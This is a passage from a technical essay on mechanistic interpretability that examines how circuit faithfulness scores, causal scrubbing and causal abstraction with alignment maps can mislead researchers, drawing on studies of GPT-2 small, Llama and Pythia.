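The older method's circuits overlapped well with those found by hand, but many scored poorly on faithfulness. On a subject-verb agreement task, its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 connections. The other methods all included a connection from the input to the first MLP that is essential for the task.

Hanna and colleagues also tested two circuits on each other's tasks. One circuit named the category of a thing (diamonds are gems), and the other named the country of a capital city. Of the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. It also matters which components the circuits share, and the category circuit was much larger.

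Miller and colleagues then showed how much the faithfulness score depends on the test method. They reviewed seven studies and found that no two had tested circuits in the same way. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, some reasonable methods gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The scores changed when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, when they ablated every word position, and when they used more sentences to calculate the mean. Calculating a percentage for each sentence before averaging raised the scores, whereas it lowered the score in the table above. The method that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, in which connections matter at particular words, gave a median score well over 100%.

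Scores for individual sentences varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

The same year, Claudia Shi and colleagues used statistical tests to assess whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into a network by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

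### Testing the jobs

These ablation tests check which parts of a network matter, but not whether researchers are right about what each part does. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing to test both. A claim about what a component computes implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for that component. If the claim is right, swapping the component's activation between those inputs should make no difference.

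The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the account as a diagram of which components compute which quantities, and from what.
2. Unfold the network into separate paths from input to output, so that a swap on one path leaves the others alone.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. Replace what each component computes with what it computes on a randomly chosen input for which, according to the account, the quantity is the same. Then do the same for the components that feed into it. Parts that the account calls irrelevant can get activations from any input.
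4. Measure performance on the task. If it falls well below the original network's, something in the account is wrong.

Suppose a researcher claims that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only which name and which position to avoid. To test this by causal scrubbing, the researcher can replace the heads' output on the sentence about Mary and John with their output on "After Anna and John had lunch, John passed a book to", since John is again the repeated name and again comes second. GPT-2 small should still answer "Mary". If the researcher had claimed that the heads pass on only the name, the replacement could equally come from a sentence in which John comes first. That would reverse the position signal, and by Wang and colleagues' formula the score difference would fall from 3.30 to −1.32, showing that the claim was wrong.

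Passing the test is still limited evidence that an account is faithful. If an account says that a component's output depends on every detail of the input, no swaps are allowed and the account passes trivially. An account can also pass because two mistakes in it offset each other. In addition, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it is often unworkable.

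### Circuits that lose the network's mistakes

The inputs a network gets wrong are a good test of a circuit, since a circuit that merely does the task well will get them right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked how often circuits gave the same answer as the network, separately for inputs the network got right and inputs it got wrong. GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 indirect-object sentences. The researchers tested circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 sentences the network got right.

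The table gives their results under mean ablation for Wang and colleagues' circuit and for circuits from three automated methods. The faithfulness score uses the usual formula, with an empty circuit as the baseline.

| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Same answer when the network is right | Same answer when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
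| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the network's mistakes gives the right answer. All three automated methods were meant to match the network's full output, including its mistakes. Under resampling ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, but its faithfulness score dropped to 0.644, and it gave the same answer as the network on only 91.2% of the sentences the network got right.

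The explanation can't only be that mistakes are too rare for a discovery method to pick up on, because a circuit can also reproduce wrong answers less well than right ones when mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to compare discovery methods on standard tasks and across circuit sizes. MIB distinguishes components that improve performance from components that have any effect, good or bad. On a set of difficult science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

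Another possible explanation is that networks tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small disturbance can flip them. This accounts for some of the gap. One circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1 reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of those with margins about as narrow as the mistakes had. It reproduced 54.9% of the mistakes. But on the indirect-object task, every circuit in the table still reproduced mistakes less often than right answers when margins were matched in this way. Not every circuit does worse on mistakes, however. In a small network that completes descriptions of Python code, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the mistakes and 65.6% of the right answers.

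The researchers then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. They made 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular word position, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences, on which the full model made 225 mistakes. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of those mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of mistakes reproduced to 41.3% at most, so the missing heads do something specific and don't just add noise that makes the circuit worse at the task.

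The added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. For example, in a sentence containing "gave a bone to" for which the enlarged circuit reproduces the network's mistake, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Swaps like this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. In 68 of those 107 cases, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed. The object being given therefore affects which name GPT-2 small suppresses, which the account of the 26 heads gives no reason to expect.

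### When the worse circuit scores higher

People also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well this works for pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the network's on 100 prompts. Then they measured how often it gave the network's own answer on 100 new prompts, and called the circuit that did so more often the better one. (For one task, they used accuracy instead.)

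One study ran four automated methods up to 30 times on each of four language-model tasks. Under resampling ablation, the circuit that gave the network's answer less often got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In most of these pairs the gap was small, and it averaged between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because a small change in probability can flip a close answer and a large change can leave a clear answer the same.

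Other ablation methods gave much worse results. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for other parts of the network. One task was to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Under zero ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit first in 53.4% of pairs for that task, which is slightly worse than chance, and the average loss was 25.5 percentage points.

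Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced activations. A circuit's components still take input from the rest of the network, and two circuits may respond differently when that input is replaced. They took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two sets of prompts and restored some of the network's real activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

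This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so it would help to know how often the same search makes a correct ranking wrong. They also used an ablation test to decide which circuit was better, measuring answers on new prompts under resampling. The 13% to 24% is therefore how often two ablation tests disagreed, and neither test measures the circuit at work in an intact network.

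### Variation between samples and sentences

If a circuit is a real part of a network, researchers should find roughly the same one each time they look. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study three ways this fails. One is that EAP-IG can find a different circuit when researchers draw a new sample of sentences from the same source. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem with a new method that weights each slope by how much the activation changed at that point, whereas EAP-IG weights all slopes equally. The new method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

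Rephrasing is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with many connections shared within each group and almost none between them. The researchers conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. Using networks trained to have few connections did not clearly help.

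That conclusion may be too strong, because Wu and colleagues compared connections, and circuits can share heads without sharing many connections. Hanna and colleagues found that even circuits for different tasks shared at least a quarter of their components, but often only 5% to 15% of their connections. Two sentence patterns might use many of the same heads, connected differently. Still, a high score on one set of patterns is a poor guide to a circuit's score on others.

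Wu and colleagues are less concerned about the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues found for individual sentences. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a circuit with 31 connections was 0.267 away from a perfect score, and a larger circuit for the same sentence was about 80 away. They found that such extremes mostly come from sentences on which the full network's result is close to its corrupted baseline, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those sentences.

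This explains the extreme percentages, but a small gap can still matter. If the network's score difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 0.2, they differ by only 0.3 but choose different names. Many of the mistakes Zhang and colleagues studied are similarly close. Such a gap may be harmless if you want to know how strongly the network prefers an answer, but it matters if you want to know which answer the network gives.

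### A circuit that outscores the network

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with an unlabelled sentence. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 1,152 attention heads, they describe heads that store the type of each example at its label, and heads that look up the labels of examples matching the unlabelled sentence. Other heads, which they call brakes, make whichever label came last less likely.

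The test of the circuit replaced the output of every head outside it, but only at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Everything earlier ran as normal, including the part that stores the examples. Performance was measured as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When the replacements were average activations over ordinary text, the circuit kept none of the behaviour but did no worse than a random set of heads, so that version of the test was uninformative. With replacements from similar prompts, a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the difference.

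They later added 110 heads found by studying meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model. For one kind of meaningless label, the model's difference was 0.55 and the circuit's was 0.89 higher. For another kind, the model's was 1.14 and the circuit's was 1.26 higher. Random sets of heads fell 0.64 and 0.98 below the model. With the model stripped of all heads as the baseline, the circuit's faithfulness score works out to about 2.3 for both kinds.

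The comparison with random heads shows that these 189 heads matter for the task. But the circuit's score of 2.3 is far from 1 because it leaves out heads that lower the difference. Removing the unnamed heads in two groups of later layers raised the difference by 0.35 to 0.99. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It may include everything the model needs to answer correctly, but it doesn't explain why the full model is so much less confident than the circuit.

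Their work also shows the risk of judging components one at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head in the 12 later layers they checked changed the difference by at most 0.12, but removing 24 of the brakes together raised it by 1.90. Dropping every head with a small individual effect would therefore have discarded the whole group. Gao and Gao describe these heads as a population and do not claim that each is needed. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, in which a head can count as necessary if removing it matters once other heads are gone.

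### What a high score licenses

A high faithfulness score shows only that the circuit, together with whatever else the researchers left running, is enough to roughly reproduce the network's result on one measurement, averaged over the inputs tested and with the kind of replacement used. It doesn't show that the parts do the jobs researchers attribute to them, that the network gets its wrong answers in the same way, or that the circuit will work on inputs phrased differently. Other circuits may score equally well. A low score is ambiguous too, because replacing activations may have disrupted a circuit that works well in the intact network.

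Researchers can draw stronger conclusions by adding other tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often the circuit agrees with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They call reproducing the model's mistakes necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Seth and colleagues replace the single score with six checks, including comparisons with random circuits of the same size and tests on new samples and reworded prompts. Causal scrubbing is the only test discussed here that checks the account's description of each part.

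For realists, a high score is weak evidence that the circuit is part of the real mechanism, because their no-miracles argument works only if wrong circuits usually fail. Geng and colleagues included ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small networks with known mechanisms, and compared each true circuit with altered copies. Under resampling, the score ranked at most 9.3% of these pairs wrongly on any task, which is encouraging, but under zero ablation the figure reached 77.2% on one task. Realists should also count a score well above 1 against a circuit, because the real mechanism includes the parts that reduce the network's performance. They can defend the indirect-object circuit as a partial description of how GPT-2 small chooses the correct name, but not as a description of how it chooses between two names in general.

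Pragmatists care about what the score helps people do. Someone who wants to improve a model's performance by removing heads may find a circuit that scores 2.3 useful. But a score of 0.956 was no help to someone trying to predict when the model would fail, because the circuit missed about 85% of the mistakes. On this view, the score is a proxy that has to be checked against each use.

On the middle position, an account may leave out whatever makes no difference to the question. Ablation tests check whether an omission makes a difference, and the choice of what replaces the ablated activations is part of the question. The heads that carry information about the bone make almost no difference to why GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, but they make a large difference to why it picks the wrong name in particular sentences. An account of its successes can therefore leave them out, while an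 account of those errors can't. Both results are facts about the network, but a researcher who reports only the average has tested only whether the heads can be left out of an account of the successes.

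## Whether causal abstraction settles which algorithm a network runs

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a network runs an algorithm. It requires interventions on the network to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Researchers must decide which interventions match, and with enough freedom in that choice, they can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

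### Two models and a translation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a function that calculates its value from other variables. In a neural network, the variables are the activations. To run the model, you set the inputs and calculate the other variables in order. To intervene on a variable, you replace its function with a constant and run the model again.

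Their example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the objects in the first pair match, and to 0 if they don't.
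2. Set B₂ in the same way for the second pair.
3. Answer "alike" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Write L for the low-level model (the network) and H for the high-level one (the algorithm). An exact transformation consists of a function τ, which translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω, which translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, they must satisfy:

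τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction adds that information by requiring, for each variable in the algorithm, a separate group of network variables and a function that computes the algorithm's variable from that group. Some network variables may belong to no group.

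Abstraction under translation is more permissive than constructive abstraction alone, because researchers may first redescribe the network's activations using any invertible function from an agreed class. They then look for a constructive abstraction of the result. Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of running an algorithm. The alignment map includes both the redescription and the grouping of the redescribed activations into the algorithm's variables.

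### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that runs the three-step algorithm. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which are each 0 or 1. Its neurons use the function ReLU(n), which is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer calculates:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of the first two neurons is above zero, and they add up to the size of the difference within the first pair. Call this difference p, and the difference within the second pair q. The second layer then calculates ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives:

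Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 counts as "alike", and anything above 0 as "not alike". The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as "not alike".

| p | q | Before the final ReLU | Output | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike | Alike |
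| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike | Alike |

The alignment map assigns the first two neurons of the first layer to B₁ and the other two to B₂. B₁ is 1 if its two neurons have equal activations. The second layer belongs to no group.

An interchange intervention tests the map. When the pairs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the network answers "not alike". Giving the first two neurons the activations they would have if the first pair were (0, 1) changes p from 0 to 1, and the network switches to "alike". In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, and the answer is also "alike". Such swaps always leave p and q at 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover every case.

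The match can fail for larger numbers. If p and q are both above zero, the objects differ in both pairs and the algorithm answers "alike". When p is the larger, the network agrees only if:

p − q ≤ 0.99(p + q), so 0.01p ≤ 1.99q, so p ≤ 199q

The same holds when p and q are swapped, so the network gives the wrong result when one difference is more than 199 times the other. For the pairs (200, 0) and (1, 0), the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network incorrectly classifies them as "not alike".

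Unusual interventions can break the match even on 0/1 inputs. Suppose someone sets the first two neurons to 5 while the objects in the second pair match. The two neurons are equal, so B₁ counts as 1 and the algorithm outputs "alike". But the later neurons receive p = 10, so the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "not alike". No input could put both neurons at 5. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by letting the map leave some states undefined, so that constructive abstraction only has to hold for activations that inputs can produce. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is therefore a claim about a certain range of inputs and interventions.

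### Why alignment search rotates the activations

This network was easy to interpret because each variable had its own neurons, which is unusual in trained networks. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pairs task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes.

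Suppose a network stores one variable as the sum of two neurons' values and another as their difference. On the base input the neurons are at 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. On the source input they are at 0 and 2, so the sum is 2 and the difference is −2. To give the base the source's sum without changing its difference, the neurons have to be at 2 and 0. Replacing one or both neurons' values with those from the source can only give (0, 1), (3, 2) or (0, 2). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the sum and difference, up to scale, separate coordinates, so either one can be swapped without changing the other.

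Distributed alignment search finds suitable axes automatically. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the swap it uses, which amounts to:

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are a layer's activations on the two inputs, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the base's position along those directions with the source's and leaves everything else alone. The search has four steps:

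1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of directions.
2. For many pairs of inputs, calculate what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Make the swap in the network, and adjust R by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.
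4. Measure how often the answers match on new pairs. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied causal abstraction to the indirect-object task. Their algorithm first determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then gives the other name. A single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, after the ninth layer, had an accuracy of 70%. Each attention head in that layer scored 0% on its own, and two of Wang and colleagues' S-Inhibition Heads together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that many heads together carry the position signal. But this measure only counts swaps that change the network's answer, so a head that narrows the gap between the two names without reversing it scores zero.

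A high score can also come from an algorithm with almost no content. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested several hypotheses about the order in which it adds them. "Add the first two, then add the third" was only partly accurate at the middle layers. "Add all three at once" was perfectly accurate at every layer, but its only intermediate step is the answer itself. They therefore combined algorithms, using different ones for different inputs. The more inputs they tried to explain with an algorithm that has real intermediate steps, the less accurate the account became.

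### Any algorithm fits any network

Rotation is a fairly modest way to redescribe a network, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require researchers to stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible function is allowed at each layer, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions and has five assumptions:

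- **Countable inputs:** you could in principle number all the possible inputs. This is true of text, since there are only countably many finite strings.
- **No lost information:** different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- **Enough room:** each step of the algorithm can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
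- **Success:** the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think large networks nearly meet these assumptions, though they admit that some may not hold, especially the one about reachable outputs.

A deliberately silly algorithm for the indirect-object task shows roughly how the proof works. The algorithm first records whether the right name is the later of the two in the alphabet, then gives the later or earlier name accordingly. Since no layer loses information, the alignment map can recover the whole sentence from the activations and compute what the algorithm would have recorded. If a researcher swaps in the record from another sentence, the map has to turn the result back into activations. Some activations lead the network to the name the algorithm would now give, so the map can return those. The proof builds the map layer by layer, using the spare neurons to keep information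 about earlier steps. GPT-2 small therefore counts as running the alphabetical algorithm, even if nothing in the network relates to the alphabet.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that the map can be found. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on the pairs task. With linear maps, the three-step algorithm fitted the first layers of their network much better than the third. With nonlinear maps, it fitted all three almost perfectly, which removed the evidence about where the network stored its variables. The most powerful maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first object before doing anything else. That algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small.

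They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm with models that had random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. These results add to the theorem, which doesn't cover untrained models because it assumes the model can do the task. A network with random weights has had no chance to learn the algorithm, so the alignment must come from the map.

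### Putnam's and Searle's objection

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. On an early view, a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states in the same order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this would make almost everything a computer. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If a program goes through states A, B, A and C, someone can label the rock's first and third states A, its second B and its fourth C, and on this view the rock has run the program.

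David Chalmers replied that passing through the right sequence of states is not enough. The program's state must have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because it would have behaved the same way if the program had received another input. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. But Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem amounts to a stronger version of the old objection, since the strange alignment maps also give the right results for interventions.

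### What more an explanation needs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limit on alignment maps, a network runs every algorithm the theorem covers. They argue that this is less absurd than it sounds, because each map lets researchers control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one while leaving the others alone. If a causal explanation only has to support this kind of control, there are no grounds for rejecting the strange maps.

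They illustrate a drawback of this view with a system that does the pairs task in a second way. It calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses this record. The three-step algorithm is an abstraction of this system under a suitable translation, in which B₂ is 1 if the record equals the answer. But to "set B₁", a researcher has to change the record and also replace the function that calculates the answer. Most people would say this system doesn't work in three steps.

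Geiger and colleagues answer that a claim about an algorithm can be true without explaining much. We usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it would do in other cases, or after more training. The task may also be open-ended. If a child compares pairs using the three steps and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can predict that the child will also be able to compare pairs of arrows. This prediction holds only if the new objects affect the same internal variables as the old ones, so a good map has to use variables that are "native" to the system.

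Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to predict whether models would still solve a task in an altered form. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might fail when the price is in Turkish lira.

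Geiger and colleagues overstate their case when they add that even powerful reversible networks could not learn the strange maps. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, this held only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The maps for the other algorithms also worked on new examples of the same kind, including in untrained networks. Generalisation is therefore a useful test only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a relevant way.

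### When a less accurate algorithm explains better

The algorithm that fits a network best may not be the one that explains it best. Suppose a network follows the three steps, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it normally enters for matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. A longer algorithm with a special exception for those faces would fit perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues note that the simple algorithm lets us say that the network mistook the faces for a match. Under the longer algorithm, the network made no mistake, because it did exactly what that algorithm requires. On Harding's account, a representation must be capable of being wrong, so we may need the less accurate algorithm to say that the network represents anything at all.

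Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the simple algorithm might deserve this role. A larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, which pushes the network towards the simple algorithm over time. Simple algorithms may also predict new cases better, since networks that generalise tend to learn compact solutions.

Whether these two reasons hold depends on the network. In the small network above, the exact algorithm for larger numbers would include the rule about one difference being 199 times the other. If the network never receives such inputs, leaving the rule out is a harmless idealization. But someone who wants to know why the network failed on (200, 0) and (1, 0) needs that rule, and calling the answer a mistake doesn't explain the failure. An occasional mismatch also doesn't show that the network is running the simple algorithm with errors, because it might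 be running a different one that usually gives the same answers.

### The dispute over illusions

If unlimited maps are too permissive, researchers could allow only rotations. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that even rotations can mislead. In their toy example, a network receives a number x and has three hidden neurons, whose activations are x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second is always 0.

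Suppose a researcher swaps activations along a direction halfway between the first two neurons. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap moves the first two neurons by 2 each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if x had been 5. The swap worked by activating the second neuron, which the network never uses, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

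To detect illusions, researchers divide a direction into one part that has no effect on the next layer and another that does. If swapping along the second part alone has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction, they count the direction as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues reply that this test would reject the right answer. The network clearly stores x in its third neuron, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the effective part changes it only to 1.8, so the third neuron is also an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' test.

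Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from real models. In GPT-2 small's MLPs, where Makelov and colleagues claimed to find illusions on the indirect-object task, the swaps produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues used a different measure, which can be large even when the network's answer hasn't changed. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only return the source's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact.

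These are good objections to the test and the experiments, but they don't show that the direction between the first two neurons explains the toy network well. Nor can we reject that direction only because swapping along it produces activations that no input would, since swapping the third neuron alone does too, giving (1, 0, 5). The difference is that the third neuron carries x to the output whenever the network runs, while the second neuron does so only during the swap. Wu and colleagues prefer to see such cases as discoveries about the geometry of a network. They may be right, but finding out what an intervention can do to a network doesn't yet show how the network normally works.

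### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem of the same kind. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, as −1 or +1. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a researcher swaps activations between two sentences along a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction, a difference in gender also shifts the activations along the verb direction. The subject's gender then appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the woman" leads to "are".

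They call this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the two must not be causally connected when the model runs normally. Unlike the first neuron in Makelov's example, the separating direction may have another use in the model.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an invertible linear map can join any two such directions. The map multiplies the difference between the two kinds of input by some factor and adds the result to the steering direction. The factor must be large enough that swapping between inputs of different kinds changes the output, but small enough that swapping between inputs of the same kind doesn't. Such a factor exists if the two kinds are far apart and the inputs within each kind are close together. They also prove a version for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

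The researchers used rotations followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a direction through which the subject's gender strongly affected the verb's number. This case is easy to catch because, without the intervention, the model doesn't base the verb's number on the subject's gender.

The other case is more worrying, because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, you carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does this too, replacing its carry value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. Searches using the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the test.

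Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations within the two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and moving along a perpendicular direction added ten to the answer or subtracted ten from it. Ordinary sums all lay in the region where the answer didn't change. When they applied the same method to the model's real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as they should if the model uses grammatical number as a variable.

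Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the two dimensions, but not proof, because other components may have compensated. The researchers could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, which makes it less likely that they had found the model's own way of carrying. Llama may still store a carry variable in some nonlinear form. More generally, Sutter and colleagues don't define exactly when two directions are causally unrelated, so whether a feature is parasitic can be a matter of judgement.

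### What should limit the alignment map?

One reason to prefer linear maps is that later components read the residual stream by multiplying it by weights, so they can easily pick out a variable that lies along a direction. But this preference assumes that networks store information along directions, which is sometimes false. Researchers have found small networks that store sequences nonlinearly and language models that seem to represent numbers on a spiral. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss such variables and would also let some parasite features through.

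Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Probing, an older method in which researchers train a small model to read a variable from a network's activations, had the same difficulty, because a powerful enough probe may learn the variable for itself. One remedy was to measure how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Researchers using alignment maps can likewise try the same kind of map on a network with random weights. Since the nonlinear maps scored perfectly on untrained Pythia models, their perfect scores on trained ones are no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear maps' scores followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress much more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Some of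 the linear maps did better than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

Geiger and colleagues think the right limit depends on what people want to explain, and may differ between brains and artificial networks or from one task to another. This seems right about which inputs and interventions an account should cover. Someone who only wants to change Llama's answers by ten can use the parasite feature, whether or not the model ever carries a one. Someone who wants to know how Llama adds needs a variable that affects its answers when nobody is intervening. But their goals don't affect whether removing a direction damages the model's arithmetic, or whether a map trained on some names works for others.

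A realist therefore needs evidence that the network uses the algorithm's variables without the alignment map's help, because the existence of a good map isn't enough to show that the network runs the algorithm. A pragmatist can accept the parasite feature as a tool for control, but has to reject it as a guide to what the model will do unaided. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the same network and algorithm can be aligned in more than one way, even when the permitted maps are agreed in advance.

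## What follows when many circuits fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually present one circuit for each behaviour, such as the 26 heads for the indirect-object task. But other circuits may pass the same tests, and some of them share almost no parts with the first. An explanation is identifiable, in a sense borrowed from statistics, if the evidence that a method allows singles it out.

### Two routes to one output

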